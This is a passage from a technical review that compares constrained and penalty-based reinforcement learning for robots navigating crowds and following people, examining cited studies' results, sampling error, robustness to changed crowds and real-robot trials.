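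Discounting is another possible explanation. Without discounting, the points for arrivals and collisions in the test results average about 9.1 per episode for the constrained policy and 8.2 for the unconstrained one. But reinforcement learning usually maximises discounted reward, which favours a fast arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and steps of 0.25 s, the arrival points alone would be worth about 4.8 for the constrained policy and 5.5 for the unconstrained one. The unconstrained learner may therefore have done well on discounted reward and still have scored lower on a plot of undiscounted reward.

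### Adjusting limits and adjusting weights

Advocates of constraints also argue that, even if penalties could produce equally good policies, a designer can control a robot's behavior more reliably by changing a constraint's limit than by changing a penalty's weight. Gong and colleagues tested this claim with their person-following robot.

In one study, researchers trained the robot with three pairs of limits, shifting the emphasis from safety to close following. They then put the same three costs into the reward as weighted penalties and doubled one weight at a time. The obstacle limit and obstacle weight stayed fixed throughout.

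| Setting | Collisions with people | Target lost | Average following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits: following 4.0, people 3.2 | 8.80% | 10.08% | 2.54 m |
| Limits: following 3.6, people 3.6 | 10.72% | 5.76% | 2.35 m |
| Limits: following 3.2, people 4.0 | 14.24% | 3.20% | 2.23 m |
| Weights: people doubled | 12.80% | 7.68% | 2.28 m |
| Weights: both at 1 | 12.88% | 8.08% | 2.26 m |
| Weights: following doubled | 15.44% | 8.72% | 2.26 m |

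Each limit varied by only about 11% from its middle value, yet every measure changed in the intended direction. Doubling the weight on people's safety lowered collisions with people by 0.08 percentage points, or one episode in 1,250. When the weight on following was doubled, the average distance stayed the same, while lost targets and collisions both increased.

Gong and colleagues conclude that limits give the designer a direct link between specification and behaviour, "which reward weight tuning fundamentally cannot offer", but two doublings are too little evidence for such a general claim.

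One problem is that Gong and colleagues tested the limits and the weights differently. They loosened one limit while tightening the other, so both changes pushed the robot in the same direction, but they never changed the two weights together. A matching test would double the weight on people's safety and halve the weight on following. Because they always changed both limits together, the effect of either limit alone also can't be determined from the results.

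The comparisons are also subject to sampling error. With 1,250 episodes per policy, the 95% margin of error on a difference in collision rate near 13% is about 2.6 percentage points, so a real two-point effect of doubling the safety weight could have gone undetected. The rise from 12.88% to 15.44% after doubling the following weight is also just within that margin. The constrained policies differ by 5.4 points in collisions with people and 6.9 points in lost targets, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

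These margins don't include variation between training runs. Gong and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each policy, but every percentage in their results corresponds to a whole number of episodes out of 1,250, which suggests a single training run per setting.

Their claim also conflicts with a simple argument about optimal policies. Let $C$ be the total following cost and $F$ everything else in the return. Suppose policy 1 is the best policy when the weight on following is $w$, and policy 2 is the best when the weight is $2w$. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

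$$F_1 - wC_1 \ge F_2 - wC_2, \qquad F_2 - 2wC_2 \ge F_1 - 2wC_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $C_2 \le C_1$. If training finds the best policy each time, doubling a weight never raises the cost it applies to. In principle, then, the direction of the effect of changing a weight is predictable, as it is for a limit, but its size is hard to predict.

The disappointing result for the following weight must then have another cause. Training may not have found the best policy, a small improvement may have been undetectable amid random variation, or the following cost may have fallen without reducing the number of lost targets. Any of these problems could also affect a constrained policy.

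### Signs of a real advantage in person following

The same study's overall results are better evidence for constraints than the test of control is. Gong and colleagues' main comparison was between the middle pair of limits and the best of their three penalty settings, the one with the doubled safety weight.

| Outcome | Constraints | Weighted penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 78.08% | 71.60% |
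| Collision with a person | 10.72% | 12.80% |
| Collision with an obstacle | 5.44% | 7.92% |
| Target lost | 5.76% | 7.68% |

The constrained robot does better on every outcome, so it hasn't reduced one kind of failure by increasing another. The number of reported settings to choose from was also the same for both methods.

As with speed, the policies should be compared at equal following distance, because a robot can avoid people more easily if it follows from further back. Linear interpolation between the constrained policies gives an estimate for one that follows at 2.28 m, the average distance of the best penalised policy. It would no longer have an advantage in collisions with people, hitting them in about 12.8% of episodes, the same rate as the penalised policy. But it would still lose its target less often, in about 4.3% of episodes compared with 7.7%.

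It isn't clear that the constraints themselves cause the improvement. The constrained version has a separate critic for each cost, while the penalised version combines everything into one reward. Separate critics may learn more accurately which actions lead to which cost. A penalty method would have the same advantage if it used separate critics and fixed the three weights. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report such a version.

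The penalised policies also use only three settings of the penalty weights, with every weight at 1 or 2. The penalties as a group may have been too weak or too strong compared with the reward for success, and three settings this close together aren't enough to identify the best penalised policy.

In this study too, much of the improvement over earlier work came from changes other than the constraint. An adapted version of HEIGHT, an earlier learned navigation system, succeeded in 52.32% of episodes, while Gong and colleagues' network, trained with the same reward, succeeded in 68.00%.

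### Results from other tasks

Results from outside social navigation are mixed. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a Lagrangian penalty did better than a fixed one. The study used PPO to train agents to collect data and then move to assigned end points, with ten random seeds and three sets of training settings for each method. The agents needed an average of 18.1 steps with a Lagrangian penalty, 27.8 with no end-point requirement, and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty for failure.

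The large penalty did far worse than no penalty, so a badly chosen weight can ruin training. But the study compared the adjustable weight with only one fixed penalty, which was deliberately large, and a moderate one might have done much better.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found nearly the opposite. In tests that included a car with a speed limit, Lagrangian methods were sensitive to how fast the multiplier changed, and swings in the multiplier disrupted learning. The study's own method, USL, uses a fixed penalty factor. If the factor was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle, but all sufficiently large factors gave almost the same learning curves.

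In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), the Lagrangian method failed at all three learning rates tried for the multiplier. The lowest rate produced an unsafe policy. The two higher rates made training unstable, and the final policies did the task much worse than the study's own method. The multiplier kept rising without settling. Constrained training therefore needs tuning too, and a fair comparison with penalties has to account for that effort.

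Yao and colleagues acknowledge that safe reinforcement learning has shown no significant advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when obstacles are sparse or static. They argue that the advantage appears in dense crowds.

*CRAX* (2026) compares PPO-Lagrangian and other constrained methods with a plain PPO policy that ignores cost, so it can't show whether constraints outperform a good penalty. The Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues has the same limitation.

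Even some supporters of constraints don't claim they always perform better. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, but grants that a fixed penalty is often an adequate baseline. It objects to treating a non-negotiable requirement as one side of a trade-off. It also accepts that some quantities, such as soft preferences and proxies, have no clear threshold. Intrusion into a buffer is such a proxy, since no one can say why 0.16 m per episode is acceptable and 0.20 m is not.

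### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive test would train penalised and constrained policies over a full range of settings and compare the two trade-off curves. In CrowdNav, the penalised policies could use six intrusion weights, from well below the one in *SoNIC* to well above it, and the constrained policies could use six cost limits. Both would use the same network, forecasts, intrusion signal and collision penalty. Plotting collision rate against average time would then show which method is safer at each speed. The test would also report timeouts, because a robot that freezes can avoid collisions without reaching its goal.

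*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of this kind for teams of agents that have to cover an area without colliding. It sets the collision limit at zero and varies the multiplier's maximum value. With a limit of zero the multiplier can never fall, so if collisions don't stop completely, it rises to its maximum and then acts as a fixed penalty weight. Sweeping the maximum therefore comes close to sweeping the penalty weight, and a test of constraints would also have to vary the collision limit.

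The number of training runs matters as much as the range of settings. In *SoNIC*, the standard deviation of collision rates between runs was 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points for the four versions compared above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, researchers would need about seven runs per setting if the standard deviation were 0.6 points and about 24 if it were 1.2. At seven runs each, twelve settings would require 84 runs.

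Both methods should also get the same tuning effort. For the constrained method, that includes the runs used to tune the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. For the penalty method, it should include ways to make penalties easier to learn from. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, for example, adds a shaping reward that discourages the robot from entering people's personal space before a collision. Researchers should choose the best settings on one set of episodes and report results on another. A third group of policies, with fixed weights but separate critics, would show whether any advantage comes from adjusting the weight or from estimating the costs separately.

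If the curves coincide, constraints might still save the designer work. To test that, researchers could give designers a target, such as collisions in at most 3% of episodes, and count the training runs each method needs to reach it. Constraints might not need fewer runs, because a policy can exceed its limit in testing, as the one with the 3% collision limit did, and the designer then has to keep adjusting the limit.

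## Whether limits hold when people behave differently

A policy that meets its cost limit in training does so only around the simulated people it trained with. If people walk differently, the policy's average cost changes, and training does not guarantee that it stays within the limit.

### Visible and invisible robots

Yao and colleagues tested this with *SoNIC*, whose simulated people normally ignore the robot as if it were invisible. They also trained policies with a robot that people saw and avoided, then ran both kinds of policy in both kinds of crowd. The table gives collision rates, averaged over three training runs with 1,250 test episodes each.

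| Training | People ignore the robot in the test | People avoid the robot in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible robot | 2.93% | 0.08% |
| Visible robot | 49.52% | 0.93% |

Policies trained with a visible robot hit someone in half of all episodes once people stopped avoiding them. The standard deviation across the three runs was only 0.49 percentage points, so one unlucky run can't explain the result. Successes and collisions add up to 100%, so the robot never ran out of time. A designer who tested each policy only in its own training crowd would still prefer these policies, because they collided in 0.93% of episodes, against 2.93% for the others.

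The robot probably learned to rely on people giving way. An ORCA pedestrian makes half of the correction needed to avoid a collision. If the robot makes none, the pedestrian makes roughly half of the remaining correction at each later step, reaching about 94% of the total in four steps, or one second. A robot among such people can therefore head straight for its goal with little constraint cost, and the critics learn to predict that this is safe. The Lagrange multiplier won't correct this behavior while the average cost stays within the limit.

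A small difference between crowds can be enough to make a training result worthless as a guarantee. Suppose that at every step, whatever the situation, the new crowd moves exactly as the training crowd would have moved with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the probability of any difference is then at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^T,$$

and the collision rate can't rise by more than that. For an episode of 70 steps and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the bound is about 50 percentage points. A policy with a 3% collision rate in training could therefore have one of up to 53% in a crowd that differs by 1% per step. Most differences of that size would do far less damage, but ruling out the bad ones requires knowing what they are.

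### The price of training as if invisible

On collisions alone, training with an invisible robot is better however often people ignore the robot. If they ignore it in 10% of episodes and avoid it in the rest, the table's figures give an average collision rate of 5.8% for policies trained with a visible robot and 0.4% for those trained with an invisible one. The policies trained with an invisible robot also have the lower rate if people always avoid the robot or always ignore it.

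Van Der Meer and colleagues also trained JESSI among people who could not see the robot, so that it would learn to take full responsibility for avoiding them. They then tested it among people who could see it. In their main comparison, each of the ten policies hit a person in at most 1.1% of episodes, including two networks that treat people as ordinary obstacles. When people do much of the avoiding, collision rates hardly distinguish careful policies from careless ones.

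The drawback of training with an invisible robot is that real people do react. An invisible robot can't change anyone's path, so it can't learn that edging forward may open a gap or that slowing down may invite someone to go first. Yao and colleagues don't report travel times for the crowd that avoids the robot, so it is unclear how much time their policy wastes by going around people who would have stepped aside. They point out that real crowds mix people who react with people who are looking at their phones, but they trained only on the two extremes. An obvious next experiment would be to use a crowd in which a random share of people notice the robot.

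Forecasts have the same problem, because where people go depends partly on where the robot goes. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a planner that chooses a path, simulates how people would respond to it, measures the forecast errors on those responses, and plans again with safety margins sized to those errors. The margins then reflect the robot's influence on the crowd. But the responses are simulated, so the margins will be wrong if real people respond differently.

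### Faster walkers and a different rule of motion

Yao and colleagues also tested two less drastic changes to the crowd. In one test, four of the 20 people could walk at up to 2.0 m/s, a third faster than anyone in training and twice as fast as the robot. In the other, everyone followed the social force model instead of ORCA. The people still ignored the robot in both tests. The table gives collision rates for the four versions of the robot that keep the collision penalty.

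| What training adds | Training crowd | 20% fast walkers | Social force crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92% | 23.04% | 2.59% |
| Fixed penalty on intrusion | 5.09% | 19.47% | 1.60% |
| Constraint on collision rate | 5.71% | 17.31% | 2.99% |
| Constraint on intrusion | 2.93% | 12.75% | 1.04% |

No limit held in any useful sense when the robots met fast walkers. The robot trained under a 3% limit on collisions hit someone in 17.31% of episodes. The study doesn't report the cost in this test for the robot with the intrusion constraint, but the share of time that robot spent in people's way rose from 2.72% to 6.82%. In the training crowd, a share that high corresponded to a cost limit of about 1.0, two and a half times the robot's own training limit of 0.4.

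The robot with the intrusion constraint still collided less often than the robot with the penalty, and the gap between their collision rates grew from 2.2 to 6.7 percentage points. However, the constrained robot's collision rate rose slightly more in proportion, by a factor of 4.4 compared with 3.8 for the penalised robot.

With three training runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.7-point gap is roughly zero to 13.5 points. A second constrained version, which predicts that people will keep walking at their current velocity, also collided in 12.75% of episodes, and its results varied much less between runs. The interval for its advantage over the penalty method is about 3.7 to 9.7 points, so that advantage is probably real.

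It is harder to say whether this comes from the constraint, because the constrained robot was again slower, taking 18.3 s to arrive among fast walkers compared with 14.3 s for the penalised robot. Yao and colleagues didn't test their faster constrained policies in this crowd. Some of the extra collisions may also have been unavoidable for any robot limited to 1.0 m/s, but how many is unknown because the test had no ideal planner for comparison.

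The social force crowd was easier for every version. With this crowd, the penalty and the intrusion constraint differ by only 0.56 points, which is within the variation between runs.

In the published version, Yao and colleagues added a test with people walking in tight groups. The constrained robot collided in 5.71% of episodes, and the version with only a collision penalty collided in 16.88%. They didn't test the intrusion penalty. CrowdNav++ averaged 18.13%, with a standard deviation of 15.20 points across three training runs, so a single run would not give a reliable estimate of its collision rate around groups.

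Yao and colleagues concede that their method reduces this kind of decline without eliminating it, and that nobody can test every way a crowd might change. The collision rate also depends heavily on the test chosen. In the crossing, merging and accelerating crowds that Li and colleagues later designed, a robot using the same method collided in 20% to 30% of episodes.

### Following a person through unfamiliar crowds

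Gong and colleagues ran similar tests with their person-following robot in four new settings. The training scenes were walled rooms up to 20 m on a side, with 40 people. The first new setting was a corridor 26 m long and 4.5 m wide, where 20 people walked in both directions. In the second, 15% of people walked at 1.4 to 1.7 m/s; the top speed in training was 1.4 m/s. The other two used social force pedestrians and groups.

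| Test crowd | Collisions with people: constraints | Collisions with people: penalties | Success: constraints | Success: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.72% | 12.80% | 78.08% | 71.60% |
| Corridor | 8.48% | 15.12% | 89.76% | 82.96% |
| 15% fast walkers | 19.36% | 23.04% | 70.56% | 68.48% |
| Social force | 20.08% | 21.68% | 64.32% | 60.64% |
| Groups | 32.64% | 39.20% | 59.68% | 56.00% |

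The constrained robot has the better figures in every row. It collided with people less often, and the difference is well outside the sampling error in the corridor and among groups, just outside it with fast walkers, and within it with social force pedestrians. The sampling error again leaves out differences between training runs. With fast walkers, the constrained robot also lost its target more often (6.72% of episodes against 3.04%), which reduced its lead in overall success to about two percentage points.

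Switching to social force pedestrians made collisions with people nearly twice as common for Gong and colleagues' constrained robot, whereas the same switch cut them by almost two-thirds in *SoNIC*. Gong and colleagues explain that in dense scenes these pedestrians change speed more sharply and bunch together. Their robot also has to stay near one person, so it can't take a wide detour around the group. The difficulty of a new rule of motion therefore depends on the task, and a good result with it in one task is little evidence of how a robot will do in another.

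The limit on following didn't carry over to the corridor either. The policy followed at an average of 2.35 m in the training rooms but 1.78 m in the corridor. The shorter distance did no harm there, since the policy rarely lost its target and hit fewer people, but a designer who had chosen the limit to produce a particular distance would not have got it.

### Training on more than one crowd

An obvious response is to vary the training crowd, which can change what a robot learns. When everyone in the simulator crossed a circle to the opposite side, the robot in *KinematicRL* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learned to wait until the crowd had cleared. It began to move among people only after the researchers varied people's starting points, destinations and walking speeds.

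The number of people mattered too. A policy trained with exactly five people did worse in larger crowds than SARL, an older design that Chen and colleagues introduced with CrowdNav. When Xu and colleagues varied the number between four and six during training, their policy did better than SARL in crowds of more than nine, well outside the training range.

A robot could meet a constraint on its average collision rate over several crowds and still collide often in one of them. Suppose people avoid the robot in 90% of training episodes, and it collides in 1% of those episodes and 20% of the rest. Its average is 2.9%, which is within a 3% limit. The designer could instead set a separate limit for each kind of crowd, with its own multiplier, as Gong and colleagues do to separate people from obstacles. That would protect only against the crowds the designer had thought of, and some of the limits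 might be impossible to meet. Yao and colleagues trained on a single kind of crowd, as did Gong and colleagues.

### Scanned buildings and animated people

Researchers have also made simulators more realistic. Habitat 3.0, a simulation platform, renders lifelike rooms and people with natural body movements. Social-HM3D, a benchmark, puts animated people into 844 environments reconstructed from scans of real interiors. It was the basis of the navigation track in the 2025 RoboSense challenge, which Xiao and colleagues entered. There, the robot had to navigate without a map or a list of people's positions, using a depth camera, a record of its own motion and the direction of its goal.

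The results were far worse than in CrowdNav. The winning team's robot hit a person in 32.4% of about 500 hidden test episodes, and none of the 16 entries got below 30.8%. Yet these scenes are less crowded, with six people in more than 80 square metres. That is at least 13 square metres per person, compared with about 7 in CrowdNav. Walls, narrow passages and a limited view presumably account for much of the difference.

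The competition also shows that a robot's distance from people may be a poor guide to how often it hits them. The winner and the official baseline, Falcon, both stayed at least half a metre from everyone for about 86.3% of time steps, but Falcon hit a person in 39.2% of episodes, nearly seven percentage points more than the winner. Under a limit on time spent within half a metre of people, the two robots would have appeared equally safe.

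Social-HM3D tests a policy on real floor plans with realistic camera images, but its simulated people still avoid one another by ORCA, walking at 0.8 to 1.2 times the robot's speed and pausing between walks. It therefore doesn't test whether the policy can handle a rushing commuter or a family walking side by side. Xiao and colleagues also trained their robot with penalties, so their result doesn't show whether a constraint would hold up better.

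### From exact positions to estimates

CrowdNav computes the cost from people's exact positions. On a robot, the policy receives estimated positions, and an error of 0.25 m in the wrong direction is as large as the whole buffer around a person.

*SoNIC*'s robot finds people with a flat laser scanner that turns about six times a second. In its developers' own tests, the detector scored 70.3% on average precision, which combines how many of the people it finds with how many of its detections are real. Yao and colleagues then discard anyone detected in less than 90% of the scans since their first detection. This filter keeps false alarms out of the policy's input, but it would also leave out someone who walks half-hidden behind others and is missed in one scan out of eight.

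The uncertainty radius doesn't help with a person the robot has missed, because it covers errors in forecasts and the robot only forecasts the movements of people it has detected. The radius can also be wrong when the robot confuses two people. Xu and colleagues report that SORT, the tracking program that *SoNIC* uses, often switches people's identities. After a switch, the program compares one person's forecast with another person's position and widens the radius, even if both walked exactly as expected.

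Errors in people's estimated positions may matter less than not seeing them at all. Xu and colleagues trained their policy on exact positions, then added errors to those positions during testing. The policy's success rate stayed high with errors of up to 0.5 m and fell markedly only at 0.7 m, which they consider well beyond the error of current detectors. However, everyone remained in view in that test.

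Limits on collisions can fail when people stand still, as Van Der Meer and colleagues show in one of their simulated tests. All the policies that needed people's positions received them from the same perception network, which sometimes failed to recognise a stationary person. SARL ran into people in 20.0% of episodes and CADRL in 36.3%. JESSI never did, which its designers attribute to its also using the laser scan directly. A robot that can avoid an unidentified object depends less on recognising every person.

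Real robots also move differently from simulated discs. SARL succeeded in 99% of Xu and colleagues' simulated episodes when the robot could change velocity instantly, and in 52% when they limited its acceleration to 0.3 m/s². At that limit, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 3.3 s and about 1.7 m to stop, so a last-moment swerve that worked in training now ends in a collision. Many robots can brake harder than this. Xu and colleagues' own policy, trained with the limit, succeeded in 84% of episodes.

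### Trials with real people

Gong and colleagues put their constrained policy on a small wheeled robot and report that it completed 7 of 10 runs. They say the others failed because the perception system missed moving obstacles or misjudged the boundaries of static ones, or because the person being followed walked faster than the robot's top speed. They conclude that the policy itself remained robust throughout. Knowing which component failed helps in deciding what to repair, but a collision would harm a bystander just as much whichever one it was. They don't report whether any of the three failures was a collision.

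Seven successes in ten runs give only a very rough estimate of the robot's true success rate, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. That interval includes the success rates of both the constrained and the penalised policy in all five simulated crowds, so we can't tell from these runs which simulated crowd is closest to reality.

The robot trials can't be used to compare the two methods either, because Gong and colleagues tried only the constrained policy on the robot. If success rates on the robot matched those in the training crowd, 78.1% and 71.6%, an experimenter would need about 700 trips with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

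Other groups report less detail. Yao and colleagues ran *SoNIC* on an outdoor terrace of more than 15 m by 20 m, and describe the robot yielding to one person and getting through dense groups. They mention occasional failures, caused by undetected people and changes in lighting, but don't give the number of trials. Van Der Meer and colleagues also don't give the number of trials for their two robots, one with a laser scanner and one with a depth camera that covered about 60 degrees. Liu and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons of collision rates, which rose from 0.5% in simulation to 16% with real people.

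### How many trials a safety claim needs

Simulation allows far more trials, but even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. If a robot collides with probability $p$ in each episode, the chance of no collision in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out at the usual standard of confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

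For 1,250 episodes without a collision, the bound is 0.24% per episode. An episode for *SoNIC*'s best policy lasts about 17.5 s, so the whole test covers about six hours of movement. Six hours without a collision is compatible with a rate of one collision every two hours in a crowd of that density. To show a rate below one in 10,000 episodes, researchers would need about 30,000 episodes with no collision.

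Running more episodes in the same simulator reduces only the sampling error. The policies trained with a visible robot collided in 0.93% of 3,750 test episodes with the kind of crowd they trained in, enough episodes to measure that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. When people ignored the robot, the same policies hit someone in half of all episodes.

Real trips are the only direct test of how people behave, and Yao and colleagues call them the most challenging setting. They plan larger trials that will count how often someone has to take control of the robot. Interventions are more common than collisions, so a modest trial can measure how often they happen. If a supervisor stepped in on 5% of trips, 400 trips would give that rate to within about two percentage points. The rate would also depend on the supervisor, since a nervous one will intervene in encounters that a calmer one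 would let the robot finish.
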